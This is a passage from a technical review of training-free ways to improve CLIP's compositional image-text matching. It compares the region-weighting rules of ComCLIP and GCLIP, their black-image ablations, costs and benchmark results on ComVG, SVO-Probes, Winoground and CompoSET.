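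Scoring boxes separately ignores how they are arranged, so it cannot identify the cat "left of the dog". Subramanian and colleagues tested whether CLIP could recognise such relations in a whole image. They generated simple scenes of coloured shapes and had six CLIP models choose between two descriptions of each. When the wrong description named an object not in the scene, accuracy was between 90% and 96%. When it reversed the relation, for example from "left" to "right", accuracy was between 43% and 53%, compared with 50% for guessing.

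ReCLIP therefore works out spatial relations from the coordinates of the boxes. For "the cat left of the dog", CLIP gives each box $i$ a probability $\pi_{\text{cat}}(i)$ of being the cat and a probability $\pi_{\text{dog}}(i)$ of being the dog. A rule sets $r(i,j)=1$ if the centre of box $i$ is to the left of the centre of box $j$, and 0 otherwise. The updated probability is

$$\pi'_{\text{cat}}(i)\propto \pi_{\text{cat}}(i)\sum_j r(i,j)\,\pi_{\text{dog}}(j)$$

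Suppose two boxes have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 of being the cat, and a third box is certainly the dog. If only the second box is to the left of the dog, the products are 0 and 0.4, and after rescaling the second box has probability 1. The rules cover left, right, above, below, bigger, smaller and inside, but not actions such as "holding" or "throwing". When a phrase contains no relation that the rules cover, ReCLIP uses the region scores alone.

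*GroundVLP* (Shen et al., 2024) later replaced the isolated regions with a heatmap of where the model responds to the phrase, and combined the heatmap with boxes from a detector. Both methods choose a region within one image, whereas ComCLIP merges the regions into a single vector to judge how well a whole image fits a whole caption.

### The steps of ComCLIP

Jiang and colleagues released ComCLIP in 2022 and published it in 2024 at NAACL, a conference on language processing. For the caption "a man holding a sign", the method works as follows:

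1. The language model GPT-3.5 splits the caption into a subject ("man"), a predicate ("holding") and an object ("sign").
2. GRiT, a *dense captioner*, draws boxes around the things in the image and writes a short description of each.
3. GPT-3.5 picks out the descriptions that match the subject and the object.
4. ComCLIP makes three sub-images: one with only the man, one with only the sign, and one with both for the predicate.
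5. CLIP embeds the whole image, the three sub-images, the full caption and the three separate words.
6. ComCLIP computes the cosine similarity between each sub-image and its word.
7. A *softmax* turns the three similarities into positive weights that add up to 1.
8. ComCLIP multiplies each sub-image embedding by its weight, adds the results to the embedding of the whole image, and compares the sum with the full caption.

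Let $v$ be the embedding of the whole image and $t$ that of the caption. The sub-images have embeddings $e_k$ and their words have embeddings $t_k$, where $k$ stands for subject, predicate or object. Then

$$s_k=\cos(e_k,t_k),\qquad w_k=\frac{e^{\beta s_k}}{\sum_j e^{\beta s_j}},\qquad v'=v+\sum_k w_k e_k,\qquad S=\cos(v',t)$$

The number $\beta$ sets how sharply the softmax reacts to differences between the similarities. A plain softmax has $\beta=1$.

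The equation in Jiang and colleagues' paper pairs the sub-image of the object with the word for the subject, so taken literally, it would score the picture of the sign against "man". This is probably a misprint, since the method otherwise matches each sub-image with its own word. The equation also omits the softmax, which appears only in the text.

The separate words affect only the weights, and the final comparison uses the full caption. If GPT-3.5 splits a caption badly, the caption embedding $t$ stays the same, but the method may add the wrong regions or weight them badly. Because ComCLIP needs only embeddings from the model, Jiang and colleagues could also apply it to two other image-text models, SLIP and BLIP2.

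Masking the image before encoding it has an advantage over reweighting patch features, because an object's patch features may already contain information about the background. Masking removes most of that background before the encoder runs, but it does not remove the associations that the model learned in training. If CLIP places a frisbee close to text about dogs, a picture of the frisbee alone may be close to that text too.

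Masking also keeps a small object at its original size. CLIP's ViT-B/32 encoder divides an image into 49 patches, so an object that fills 5% of the picture covers only two or three, and the rest are mostly black. Cropping, as in ReCLIP, would enlarge the object but discard its position and its size relative to the scene.

### What GCLIP changes

*Compositional Image-Text Matching and Retrieval by Grounding Entities* (Vongala, Srivastava and Košecká, 2025) keeps the basic idea of ComCLIP in a method called Grounding CLIP, or GCLIP. Instead of GRiT, GCLIP uses Grounding DINO, a detector that takes a phrase from the caption, such as "sign", and returns a box for it. GRiT describes an image without access to the caption, so it might call the sign "a white board", and GPT-3.5 then has to recognise that this is the sign. GRiT can also describe the same object several times, which leads to redundant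 sub-images.

For longer captions, GPT-3.5 first lists the objects, their attributes and the relations between them, then joins each object and its attributes into a short phrase. For example, "A gray dog plays in the sand at the ocean" becomes "gray dog", "sand" and "ocean". Including the attributes can help the detector choose between two dogs in an image.

For the relation, GCLIP uses the smallest box that contains both objects. If the man's box runs from 50 to 150 pixels across the image and the sign's from 140 to 200, the relation box runs from 50 to 200. Its vertical limits follow the same rule. This box can include things between the two objects, such as a rope that one person throws to another. But when the objects are far apart, it covers most of the picture and brings back much of the background.

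GCLIP also drops the softmax and uses the cosine similarities themselves as weights:

$$v'=v+s_{\text{subj}}\,e_{\text{subj}}+s_{\text{obj}}\,e_{\text{obj}}+s_{\text{rel}}\,e_{\text{rel}}$$

For a caption with $K$ noun phrases, the formula becomes $v'=v+\sum_{k=1}^{K}s_k e_k$, which has no separate term for relations. The final score is again the cosine similarity between $v'$ and the embedding of the full caption.

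Vongala and colleagues describe the procedure in several conflicting ways. In the account of their experiments, they make the relation image by combining the two sub-images, which would leave out whatever lies between the boxes. Their pseudocode compares each region with a complete subject-relation-object phrase instead of its own noun phrase, and it adds no relation region. Anyone reproducing their results would need to find out which version produced them.

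### One caption under both rules

Suppose that for a photograph of a man holding a sign, the man's sub-image has a similarity of 0.22 to "man", the sign's has 0.28 to "sign", and the image of both has 0.25 to "holding". These invented numbers are in the usual range for CLIP. The weights depend heavily on the rule:

| Region | Similarity to its word | Softmax, $\beta=1$ | Softmax, $\beta=100$ | GCLIP |
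|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| Sign | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.95 | 0.28 |
| Both, for "holding" | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

The ratio of two softmax weights is $e^{\beta(s_1-s_2)}$. The scores of the sign and the man differ by 0.06, so the ratio of their weights is 1.06 at $\beta=1$ and about 400 at $\beta=100$. With a plain softmax ($\beta=1$), ComCLIP therefore adds nearly the average of the three regions. When the scores are multiplied by 100, it adds almost only the sign. GCLIP gives the sign 1.27 times the weight of the man, so its weights are more uneven than those of the plain softmax.

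A factor of 100 is a natural choice because CLIP's own softmax uses it. All the CLIP models studied in *A Practitioner's Guide to Continual Multimodal Pretraining* (2024) had learned a temperature of exactly 0.01, which multiplies every score by 100. When a user passes an image and a text together to OpenAI's CLIP code, it returns similarities that already include this factor, so the factor can enter the weights without anyone choosing it.

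It is unclear which version ComCLIP's published results used. Jiang and colleagues show an example with a final score of 21.54. A cosine similarity cannot exceed 1, so they must have scaled this score, but they may not have scaled the similarities that determine the weights. Vongala and colleagues write that ComCLIP applies its softmax to "unnormalized scores". If that means inner products of vectors that were not normalized to length one, $\beta$ would in effect be the product of the two vectors' lengths and could differ between regions.

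The README for Jiang and colleagues' code lists the models and commands but no scaling factor, so a user should check the scripts for one. Printing the weights for a few images is a quick way to test whether one is applied. The softmax is running on plain cosine similarities if the weights are always close to one third, and on similarities multiplied by a large factor if one region usually gets nearly all the weight.

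### What happens when a region fits badly

The rules also differ on the wrong image. Suppose the man is holding a pair of glasses, which the detector returns as the best match for "sign". The similarities might be 0.24 for the man, 0.17 for the glasses and 0.22 for "holding". At $\beta=100$, the weights are 0.88, 0.00 and 0.12. The glasses, which show the mismatch, get almost no weight, so the method mostly adds the region of the man, who fits the caption, to the image embedding again.

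A softmax also depends only on the differences between similarities. It would give the same weights for 0.12, 0.18 and 0.15 as for 0.22, 0.28 and 0.25, although every region in the first set fits its word much less well. GCLIP's rule would give the first set a total weight of 0.45 and the second 0.75, so regions that fit badly add less to the image embedding. Vongala and colleagues justify dropping the softmax by arguing that it treats the parts of a sentence as independent, but a softmax makes the regions compete, since one can gain weight only if another loses it. A more concrete reason to drop it is that it discards the overall level of fit.

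Vongala and colleagues give scores for a real pair of this kind. The caption is "a man is holding a sign", and the man in the wrong image holds glasses:

| Method | Right image | Wrong image | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.2112 | 0.2123 | −0.0011 |
| ComCLIP | 0.2152 | 0.2226 | −0.0074 |
| GCLIP | 0.2259 | 0.2151 | +0.0108 |

ComCLIP makes CLIP's error larger here, which could happen if it gives most of the weight to the man. However, GCLIP also uses different boxes, so the example cannot show how much of the difference comes from the weights. Vongala and colleagues chose the example to illustrate their method, so it does not show how often such cases occur.

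Captions with a single object are another special case. A softmax over one number is always 1, whatever the similarity, while GCLIP would give the region a weight of about 0.25. This matters in the earlier example of a landbird over water, in which the bird shifted the margin by 0.04 toward the right label and the water shifted it by 0.06 toward the wrong one. If the sub-image adds the same evidence about the bird and nothing else, a region with weight $w$ changes the margin to

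$$0.04\,(1+w)-0.06$$

The label is correct when $w$ is above 0.5. ComCLIP's weight of 1 gives a margin of $+0.02$, while GCLIP's weight of 0.25 gives $-0.01$, so GCLIP still gets the label wrong. Both methods only add to the whole-image embedding, so the water contributes as much as before but makes up a smaller share of the total.

### Why the scores rise for almost any image

The final scores also depend on how well each image vector fits the full caption. Suppose the similarity to "a man holding a sign" is 0.24 for the whole image, 0.20 for the man, 0.23 for the sign and 0.26 for both together. All vectors have length one, and any two of the four image vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.7. With GCLIP's weights from the first example, the score is

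$$S=\frac{0.24+0.22\cdot0.20+0.28\cdot0.23+0.25\cdot0.26}{\lVert v'\rVert}=\frac{0.413}{1.581}\approx0.261$$

If $a_i$ are the weights of the four image vectors, including the 1 for the whole image, then the length in the denominator satisfies $\lVert v'\rVert^2=0.3\sum a_i^2+0.7\left(\sum a_i\right)^2$. The score is 0.263 with the plain softmax and 0.257 with the softmax at $\beta=100$.

All three scores are above the original 0.24, although the regions fit the caption slightly worse on average than the whole image does. Adding vectors that point in somewhat different directions partly cancels their differences. The length of the sum therefore grows more slowly than its inner product with the caption, which raises the cosine similarity. A higher score after reweighting is not evidence of a better match, and a user who accepts images above a fixed score, such as 0.25, would need to choose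 a new threshold.

The effect does less harm when the method compares two images for the same caption, because it affects both images similarly. It can distort the choice between captions for one image, because GCLIP adds a region for each noun phrase. Suppose the whole image and every region have a similarity of 0.24 to either caption, each region has a weight of 0.25, and the cosine similarity between image vectors is again 0.7. A caption with one noun phrase then gets a score of 0.252, and a caption with four gets 0.269. The difference of 0.017 is larger than the margin by which GCLIP chose the right image in the example with the sign.

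More phrases also increase the weight of the regions relative to the whole image. With eight phrases at about 0.25 each, the regions have a total weight of 2, twice that of the whole image. A softmax keeps the total at 1 for any number of phrases. Dividing GCLIP's sum by $K$ would remove the dependence on caption length, but it would also reduce the regions' weight, so it would need its own test.

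A useful control is to give every region the same fixed weight. With a weight of 0.25 for each region, the score in the example above is 0.261, the same as GCLIP's to three decimals. If fixed weights work as well on a whole test set, a method's gains come from adding the regions and not from weighting them by importance.

### Whether the weights correct for a confounder

Jiang and colleagues derive ComCLIP from causal inference. They treat the misleading associations of individual objects as a *confounder*, a common cause that makes two things occur together even if neither affects the other. For example, parks have both frisbees and dogs, so pictures with frisbees often have captions that mention dogs.

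The method they invoke is *back-door adjustment*. If $X$ is the image, $Y$ the match with the text and $z$ a value of the confounder, the formula is

$$P(Y\mid do(X))=\sum_z P(Y\mid X,z)\,P(z)$$

The expression $do(X)$ means that someone sets $X$ from outside instead of merely observing it. The ordinary probability uses different weights:

$$P(Y\mid X)=\sum_z P(Y\mid X,z)\,P(z\mid X)$$

For example, suppose $X$ is the presence of a frisbee and $Y$ is a caption that mentions a dog. Among pictures with frisbees, 30% of those taken in parks and 10% of the others have such a caption. Park pictures make up 80% of the pictures with frisbees but only 20% of all pictures. The ordinary probability is $0.8\cdot0.3+0.2\cdot0.1=0.26$. The adjusted probability is $0.2\cdot0.3+0.8\cdot0.1=0.14$, because the adjustment weights park pictures by their share of all pictures instead of their share of pictures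 with frisbees.

$P(z)$ has to be the same for every image and caption, but ComCLIP's weight $w_k$ depends on how well a region of the image fits a word of the caption. In the examples above, with $\beta=100$ and the same caption, the sign region had a weight of 0.95 in one picture and 0.00 in the other. If these weights resemble any probability, it is one that depends on both the image and the text, which is further from $P(z)$ than the unadjusted $P(z\mid X)$ is.

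The regions are not confounders either. Back-door adjustment requires that $X$ does not affect $z$, and that $z$ blocks every path connecting $X$ and $Y$ through a common cause. Jiang and colleagues define the sub-images as functions of the image, so changing the image changes them, which violates the first condition. Fixing the image also fixes every sub-image, so there are no other values to average over.

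The operations also differ, since the formula averages probabilities, while ComCLIP adds vectors and then computes one cosine similarity. ComCLIP also gives the whole image a weight of 1, which has no counterpart in the formula. The association between frisbees and dogs arose in the training data. At test time, a frozen model's score is a fixed function of the image and the caption, so no hidden common cause affects it.

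Jiang and colleagues say that they do not make strong causal claims. The causal account is best read as the motivation for looking at objects separately. It does not guarantee that adding regions removes a spurious relation, and evidence for that has to come from experiments.

A method closer to a real adjustment would keep the man and the sign, place them in many different scenes in fixed proportions, and average the scores. It would require a list of scenes and an estimate of how common each one is. It would also assume that CLIP treats composite pictures like ordinary photographs, which is uncertain.

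The method can still help without the causal argument. In the frisbee example from *ComCLIP*, the subject region can distinguish the two pictures because only one contains a man. The frisbee's sub-image looks much the same in both.

### Matching words to patches without a detector

*ABE-CLIP* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates a problem with splitting captions into words, using a picture of a blue scooter in front of a green vintage car. A method that separates "green" from "car" no longer represents which object is green. Keeping "green vintage car" together doesn't solve the problem, because CLIP scores the picture higher for "blue vintage car" than for the correct phrase.

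ComCLIP uses the scores of separate phrases only as weights and then compares the image with the full caption, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as combining those scores. Their objection therefore applies to the weights. A region could get a high weight for the wrong reason, and CLIP's errors in matching the full caption would remain.

Their own method, ABE-CLIP, is also training-free but needs no detector. It compares the vector of each word or word piece in the caption with every patch feature, averages the five highest similarities for each word, and then averages over all words. If $\phi_i$ is the result for word $i$ of $M$, the local score is

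$$S_{\text{base}}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\phi_i$$

ABE-CLIP then adjusts the word vectors. In the example, it shifts "car" towards "green" and away from "blue". It estimates both shifts by measuring how adding the colour changes the vectors of similar nouns. Recomputing the local score with the adjusted vectors gives $S_{\text{refine}}$. The method adds the size of the change between the two scores, so the new local score is

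$$S_{\text{local}}=S_{\text{refine}}+\lvert S_{\text{refine}}-S_{\text{base}}\rvert=\max(S_{\text{base}},\;2S_{\text{refine}}-S_{\text{base}})$$

The second form shows that the rule, oddly, counts the adjustment twice when it raises the score and ignores it when it lowers the score. Evidence that a colour belongs to a different object can therefore never reduce the local score below its starting value. The final score gives this local score a weight of 0.7 and CLIP's ordinary score a weight of 0.3. Zhang and colleagues chose these weights by searching on the test datasets.

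The gains are small with plain CLIP. On the attribute part of ARO, where chance is 50%, accuracy rose from 61.9% to 67.1% for ViT-B/16 and from 61.6% to 62.8% for ViT-L/14. With FG-CLIP, a model trained to match image regions with phrases, accuracy rose from 64.7% to 84.5%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that plain CLIP's patch features do not match individual words well. In their heatmaps, CLIP fails to locate a strawberry or the floor, while FG-CLIP picks out some of the relevant patches.

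This is a good reason for ComCLIP and GCLIP to use a separate detector, which finds the sign so that CLIP only has to encode it. Someone who already has a model with region training could try ABE-CLIP, which does not use a detector. Zhang and colleagues designed it for attributes and did not examine spatial or other relations.

### What the extra regions cost

Jiang and colleagues report a running time of 0.24 seconds for CLIP and 0.25 seconds for ComCLIP, but both times assume that the sub-images and words are already available. They exclude the time GRiT takes to process the image and the time GPT-3.5 takes to split the caption and match the region descriptions to it. These steps may well take longer than running CLIP.

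The number of model runs is a better measure of the computation required. For one image and one caption, plain CLIP runs each encoder once. ComCLIP encodes four images and four texts, runs GRiT and calls a language model. GCLIP replaces GRiT with Grounding DINO but also encodes three sub-images for a simple caption, and more for a longer one.

In image search, the difference is much larger. Plain CLIP can embed a collection once and store the vectors. For each new query, it only has to embed the text and compute one inner product per image. The image vectors in ComCLIP and GCLIP depend on the caption, so a user cannot store them in advance. For a query with three noun phrases and a collection of 1,000 images, GCLIP would have to search every image for the three phrases and encode up to 3,000 sub-images.

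Vongala and colleagues avoid this by using plain CLIP to select ten images and applying GCLIP only to those. A query with three phrases then needs at most 30 sub-images. But because GCLIP only reorders these ten images, it cannot recover the right one if CLIP ranked it eleventh or lower.

Vongala and colleagues criticise ComCLIP for requiring a lot of computation, but acknowledge that GCLIP's detector and language model also add time. Which method needs less computation depends on the use. GRiT's descriptions do not depend on the caption, so a user with a fixed collection of images can run GRiT once on each and store the region embeddings. Only the choice of regions, their weights and the final sum then change with each query. Grounding DINO needs phrases from the caption, so it has to run again for every new query. For a single comparison, however, it avoids describing objects that are not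 in the caption.

The language model also makes results harder to reproduce. The commands in ComCLIP's README require an OpenAI key, and OpenAI can change or withdraw the model they use. Someone who substitutes a newer model may get different words and regions for the same caption. Storing the parsed captions and chosen boxes with the results lets researchers distinguish these changes from changes in the image-text model.

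## What the reported gains come from

Adding regions raises the score of almost any image, so accuracy is a better measure than the score of whether ComCLIP and GCLIP help. Both methods pick the right image slightly more often than plain CLIP. The gains are clearest when the two images show different subjects, a difference that a method can detect without recognizing a relation. Some of ComCLIP's gain also remains when its sub-images are completely black.

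### Subjects, predicates and objects

Jiang and colleagues tested ComCLIP on ComVG and SVO-Probes, which both ask for the right one of two images. Vongala and colleagues later reran ComCLIP on both datasets alongside GCLIP. The table shows the results on ComVG with the ViT-L/14 encoder, with changes from plain CLIP in percentage points:

| Part that differs | Pairs | CLIP | ComCLIP, original | ComCLIP, rerun | GCLIP |
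|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | 1,536 | 88.6% | +1.4 | +1.2 | +3.8 |
| Predicate | 1,280 | 68.5% | +0.5 | +1.4 | +0.9 |
| Object | 2,584 | 93.9% | +0.9 | −0.2 | +0.4 |

Jiang and colleagues list the numbers of pairs in a different order from the table, with 2,584 for subjects, 1,536 for predicates and 1,280 for objects. This is probably a mistake, because their order would give CLIP an overall accuracy of 84.1%, not the published 86.4%. The table's order reproduces the published totals for CLIP, GCLIP and the rerun of ComCLIP to within 0.03 points.

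ComCLIP's original predicate gain then amounts to about 7 pairs out of 1,280. GCLIP gets 12 more predicate pairs right than CLIP, 11 more object pairs and 58 more subject pairs. To judge such numbers, one needs to know how many decisions changed in each direction. If a method corrects $r$ errors and introduces $g$ new ones among $n$ pairs, then

$$\text{gain}=\frac{r-g}{n},\qquad \text{standard error}\approx\frac{\sqrt{r+g}}{n}$$

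If GCLIP corrected 36 predicate pairs and introduced errors on 24 others, the net gain would be 12 pairs with a standard error of about 8, which is weak evidence of improvement. The evidence for the subject gain of 58 pairs is much stronger, because even if GCLIP had changed 200 decisions, the standard error would be 14 pairs. The uncertainty is larger in both cases because ComVG reuses its images many times, so the pairs are not independent.

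A correct answer on a predicate pair may also come from something other than the relation. Vongala and colleagues show a pair for the caption "a man is swinging a racket" in which the wrong image differs in the verb. GCLIP scores the right image higher than the wrong one (0.2260 against 0.2101), while ComCLIP scores it lower (0.2153 against 0.2182). But someone in mid-swing has a distinctive pose, which a sub-image with only the man would still show, so GCLIP could be right without using the position of the racket.

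On SVO-Probes, GCLIP gained 2.1 points for subjects, 1.5 for objects and 1.0 for predicates, while ComCLIP gained 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. SVO-Probes is a useful check because ComVG's images come from Visual Genome, which was also part of the training data for GRiT, the model that finds regions for ComCLIP. Vongala and colleagues suggest that this overlap explains ComCLIP's small lead over GCLIP on ComVG predicates. They acknowledge that GCLIP still does worse on verbs than on subjects and objects.

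GCLIP differs from ComCLIP in both its detector and its weights, so these comparisons don't show which is responsible for its larger gains. Testing GCLIP's boxes with ComCLIP's softmax, and ComCLIP's boxes with GCLIP's weights, would separate their effects.

### The rerun and a stronger model

With the smaller ViT-B/32 encoder, ComCLIP originally scored 84.75% on ComVG, compared with 82.45% for CLIP. Vongala and colleagues got 83.12% when they reran it, which reduced the gain from 2.3 points to 0.7. The drop could be due to different softmax scaling or a changed version of the language model. People who apply ComCLIP may not get the larger gain.

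Their rerun appears to be the only one by another group, and they were proposing a competing method. *Bridging the Gap Between Multimodal Foundation Models and World Models*, a 2025 thesis, reprints the original results, so it is not a second confirmation. It attributes ComCLIP's smaller gains on SVO-Probes to flawed samples in that dataset, but in the rerun with ViT-L/14 the gains were almost the same, at 0.55 points on ComVG and 0.53 on SVO-Probes.

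Vongala and colleagues also applied both methods to SLIP, a relative of CLIP with an extra training objective for images, and to BLIP2, a stronger model with an additional training stage. These are the accuracies on ComVG:

| Model | Pairs | No regions | With ComCLIP | With GCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLIP | All | 80.13% | 82.27% | 82.63% |
| SLIP | Predicate | 61.33% | 63.05% | 62.97% |
| CLIP | All | 86.38% | 86.93% | 87.85% |
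| CLIP | Predicate | 68.52% | 69.92% | 69.45% |
| BLIP2 | All | 93.00% | 92.66% | 93.15% |
| BLIP2 | Predicate | 83.52% | 82.81% | 82.73% |

The regions add less when the model is better. With BLIP2, ComCLIP lowers the total, and both methods lower predicate accuracy. The predicate losses are only 9 and 10 pairs, so they are no more certain than the small gains with CLIP. On SVO-Probes, BLIP2's predicate accuracy fell by 0.3 points with ComCLIP and rose by 0.4 with GCLIP. These results give no good reason to expect either method to improve a strong model's predicate accuracy.

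The choice of model affects accuracy far more than either method does. Plain BLIP2 is 15 points more accurate than plain CLIP on ComVG's predicate pairs, more than ten times the gain either method adds to CLIP. A user who can switch models should probably try that first.

### What black sub-images add

In an ablation to test what the sub-images contribute, Jiang and colleagues replaced all three with black pictures, which contain no information about the scene. This version scored 83.33% on ComVG with ViT-B/32. It beat CLIP by 0.9 points, which is 38% of ComCLIP's original gain. Its score was also slightly above the 83.12% that Vongala and colleagues measured for ComCLIP with real regions.

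Another version used the original image for all three sub-images. Its result on ComVG was identical to CLIP's, as it should be, because the summed vector is then twice the original embedding, and doubling a vector does not change its cosine similarity to other vectors.

The black version is different because it adds a vector that points in a new direction. Let $b$ be the embedding of a black picture. The three softmax weights add up to 1 whatever their values, so the new image vector is always $v+b$. If all vectors have length one before the sum, the score for a caption $t$ is

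$$S=\frac{v\cdot t+b\cdot t}{\lVert v+b\rVert}=\frac{v\cdot t+b\cdot t}{\sqrt{2+2\,v\cdot b}}$$

When two images compete for one caption, $b\cdot t$ is the same for both, so the numerators keep their order. The lengths in the denominator can differ, however. An image that is less similar to the black picture has a shorter summed vector, which raises its score relative to the other image. The following invented example uses $b\cdot t=0.18$:

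| | Right image | Wrong image |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the caption | 0.240 | 0.245 |
| Similarity to the black picture | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Length of the summed vector | 1.732 | 1.789 |
| Score after adding $b$ | 0.242 | 0.238 |

CLIP picks the wrong image, and adding the same vector to both images reverses the choice. With these similarities to the caption, it would be enough for the wrong image to be about 0.04 more similar to the black picture than the right image is. If the right image were the one closer to black, the addition would favor the wrong image.

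The effect can therefore help or hurt. With ViT-L/14, black sub-images gave no gain on ComVG, and on SVO-Probes they did worse than plain CLIP with both encoders. The ViT-B/32 result shows that a gain of nearly a point doesn't require any region content, but the share of ComCLIP's gain that is an artefact isn't always 38%.

The same effect may occur in the real method. A sub-image with a small object is mostly black, so its embedding probably resembles $b$ somewhat. GCLIP needs its own control because its weights do not add up to 1. With black sub-images, it would add $b$ multiplied by the sum of the black picture's similarities to the caption's words. This sum depends on the caption but not on the image, so GCLIP would also add the same vector to both candidates.

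When a model chooses between two captions for one image, the length $\lVert v+b\rVert$ is the same for both captions and cannot change their order. Adding the black vector instead raises the score of the caption that better fits a black picture, relative to the other caption. The result for choosing between two images therefore does not carry over, and a control for this kind of test has to add the black vector and compare the captions again.

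### Winoground

On Winoground, Jiang and colleagues report that ComCLIP raised CLIP's image score from 11.25% to 15.75% and its group score from 9.0% to 10.5%. Of the 400 items, ComCLIP got 63 right on the image score, 18 more than CLIP, and 42 right on the group score, 6 more than CLIP. Random guessing would get about 100 and 67 right, respectively.

CLIP's baseline group score varies between papers by as much as ComCLIP's 1.5-point gain. For the same ViT-B/32 encoder, Thrush and colleagues measured 8.0%, and Delisle and Perona (2026), in *CompoSET*, measured 7.5%. ComCLIP's gain could be real, but comparing its score with a CLIP score from another paper could double the gain.

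The larger rise in the image score need not come from relations either. CLIP often picks the same image for both captions. Suppose the first image beats the second by 0.012 for its own caption and by 0.004 for the other, so CLIP picks it both times. If the added vectors lower the first image's score by 0.008 relative to the second for both captions, the differences become $+0.004$ and $-0.004$, and CLIP picks the right image for each caption.

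The shift is the same for both captions, so it adds no information about which caption belongs to which image. CLIP's original scores already contained that information, and the shift only let it affect the result. Running the black version on Winoground would show whether this happens often enough to explain the 18 items.

### Reordering ten search results

Vongala and colleagues also tested GCLIP on image search, using 1,000 captions each from Flickr30k and COCO. They report that Recall@1, the share of captions for which the right image comes first, improved by 12% on Flickr30k and 0.4% on COCO, but they don't make clear whether these are percentage points. If they are, the gains correspond to 120 and 4 captions.

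The evaluation reorders only CLIP's top ten images, as in earlier work by Jiang and colleagues, so Recall@1 cannot exceed CLIP's Recall@10. It measures how well a method picks among images that CLIP already ranks highly. These images often contain different objects, so a better ranking is not evidence that the method recognizes relations between objects.

Search results can also improve without any information about regions. CLIP gives some images high scores for a wide range of captions, and these images, known as *hubs*, displace the right ones. On COCO, one image came first for 162 captions. Chowdhury, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Nearest Neighbor Normalization Improves Multimodal Retrieval*, correct for this by subtracting a fixed number from each image's score. For image $i$ with embedding $v_i$, the corrected score is

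$$s'(i,t)=v_i\cdot t-\alpha\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}v_i\cdot t_j$$

Here $t_1,\dots,t_k$ are the embeddings of the $k$ captions from a reference collection that fit the image best, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. The second term is the same for every query. The correction raised CLIP's Recall@1 from 58.8% to 64.6% on Flickr30k and from 30.4% to 37.5% on COCO. With it, the most frequent COCO hub ranked first for only 48 captions.

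These figures come from searches of the full test sets, with $\alpha$ and $k$ tuned on held-out data, so one cannot subtract them from GCLIP's gains. They do show that an adjustment can have a large effect even if it ignores the query's content. A fair test of GCLIP would apply this correction to the same ten images and measure any further gain from the regions.

Adding a fixed vector might partly correct for hubs too. Levi and Gilboa (2024), in *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, found that CLIP's image embeddings are not centred on the origin. An image's average similarity to other images can be estimated from its similarity to their mean vector. If the black picture's embedding lies near that mean, adding it lowers the scores of typical images relative to unusual ones. Typical images are not necessarily hubs, so this is only a possible explanation for the ComVG result. A user can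 test whether the black picture's embedding lies near the mean by computing the cosine similarity between the two.

### Random regions as a control

Other work on adding regions suggests that their content can help, but that their exact position may matter less than expected. *MINER* (Alquwayfili, AlMeshal and colleagues, 2026) searches crowded photographs for a small object named in the query. In most cases, the object's box covers less than 1% of the image. The method encodes several crops of each image with the unchanged model and picks the crop most similar to the query. It then adds 60% of the whole-image score to 40% of that crop's score and corrects the result for hubs.

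They compared several ways of placing the crops, using the SigLIP 2 model. The table gives Recall@1 on their two test sets, which they built from COCO and Flickr30k. Every row includes the hub correction, so the differences come from the crops:

| Crops | COCO images | Flickr30k images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.29% | 52.28% |
| Random positions | 51.06% | 52.84% |
| Guided by the model's attention | 51.40% | 53.13% |
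| 3 × 3 grid | 51.96% | 53.69% |
| Centre and four corners | 52.36% | 53.84% |

Random crops achieved more than a third of the best method's gain. Five crops in fixed positions did better than five placed according to the model's attention. Alquwayfili and colleagues conclude that covering the whole image matters more than placing the crops precisely. Their formula also predicts that masking out the named object would eliminate the gain, because no crop could then match the query better by showing that object.

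This evidence supports adding regions for small objects. It doesn't transfer directly to ComCLIP, which uses the caption to choose its regions and masks the image instead of cropping it. But it shows why black pictures alone are not a sufficient control. ComCLIP should also be compared with a version that uses random boxes of the same sizes. If random boxes do as well, the detector and the language model add computation without improving the result.

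### Evidence that would point to relations

A gain can be attributed to relations only if the paired images show the same objects in the same scene. The two images in a Winoground pair are separate photographs, and about 97% of their pixels differ, so a method may succeed because one photograph happens to fit a word better.

The CompoSET benchmark avoids most of this problem by using edited copies of the same synthetic scene. It has 1,776 image pairs from 80 scenes, and on average only 8% of the pixels change. Some edits change one property, such as the colour of a tin. Others swap a property between two objects, so a red tin and a blue bottle become a blue tin and a red bottle. The scoring follows Winoground, and the chance level for the group score is 16.7%.

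Delisle and Perona tested 22 models with separate image and text encoders, and the best had a group score of 13.9%. For edits that change one colour, scores ranged from 17.2% to 52.4%. For edits that swap two colours, 21 of the 22 models scored 5.8% or less. Delisle and Perona infer that the models systematically prefer the wrong combination. But a model can also score below chance by preferring the same caption for both images, as on Winoground.

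A test of region reweighting still needs to compare single changes with swaps. A method that only recognises objects or colours better should improve mainly on the single changes. Better scores on swapped colours would show that it connects colours to objects, and the 100 position swaps and 45 role swaps would test relations. With only 45 items, the standard error of a group score near chance is almost six points, so a convincing test of roles would need more role swaps.

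The joint region, which is meant to capture the relation, also needs a separate test. This test would keep the subject and object regions, replace the joint region with a black image, and compare accuracy on predicate pairs. If accuracy stays the same, the joint region contributed nothing. If it falls, the joint region might still have helped only by showing each object again, so a second test would keep both objects visible but rearrange them.

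When a model has to choose between two captions, shuffling the images so that they no longer match the captions shows how much of a gain comes from the text. Wei, Zhu and colleagues ran this control in *Flow-CLIP* (2026) on several models, including LABCLIP, which trains a linear map on CLIP's text embeddings. On the relation part of ARO, LABCLIP scored 81.5% with the right images and 64.9% with shuffled ones. Chance is 50%, so nearly half of its lead over chance remained. If a region method's gain comes from the images, that gain should disappear when the images are shuffled.

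Wei and colleagues also count corrected and new errors for their own method, Flow-CLIP, which trains additional scoring layers on top of the unchanged encoders. They compare it with a version that adjusts only the score for the whole caption. On 3,213 pairs that test which object has which attribute, the full method corrected 352 errors and introduced 120. On a test of spatial relations, it corrected 155 and introduced 213. An average over both tests would have hidden the spatial loss. The published ComCLIP and GCLIP accuracies give only the net change, so rerunning both methods and storing each decision would be an easy way to find out whether the small predicate gains are more than noise.

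## Reducing the weight of the background

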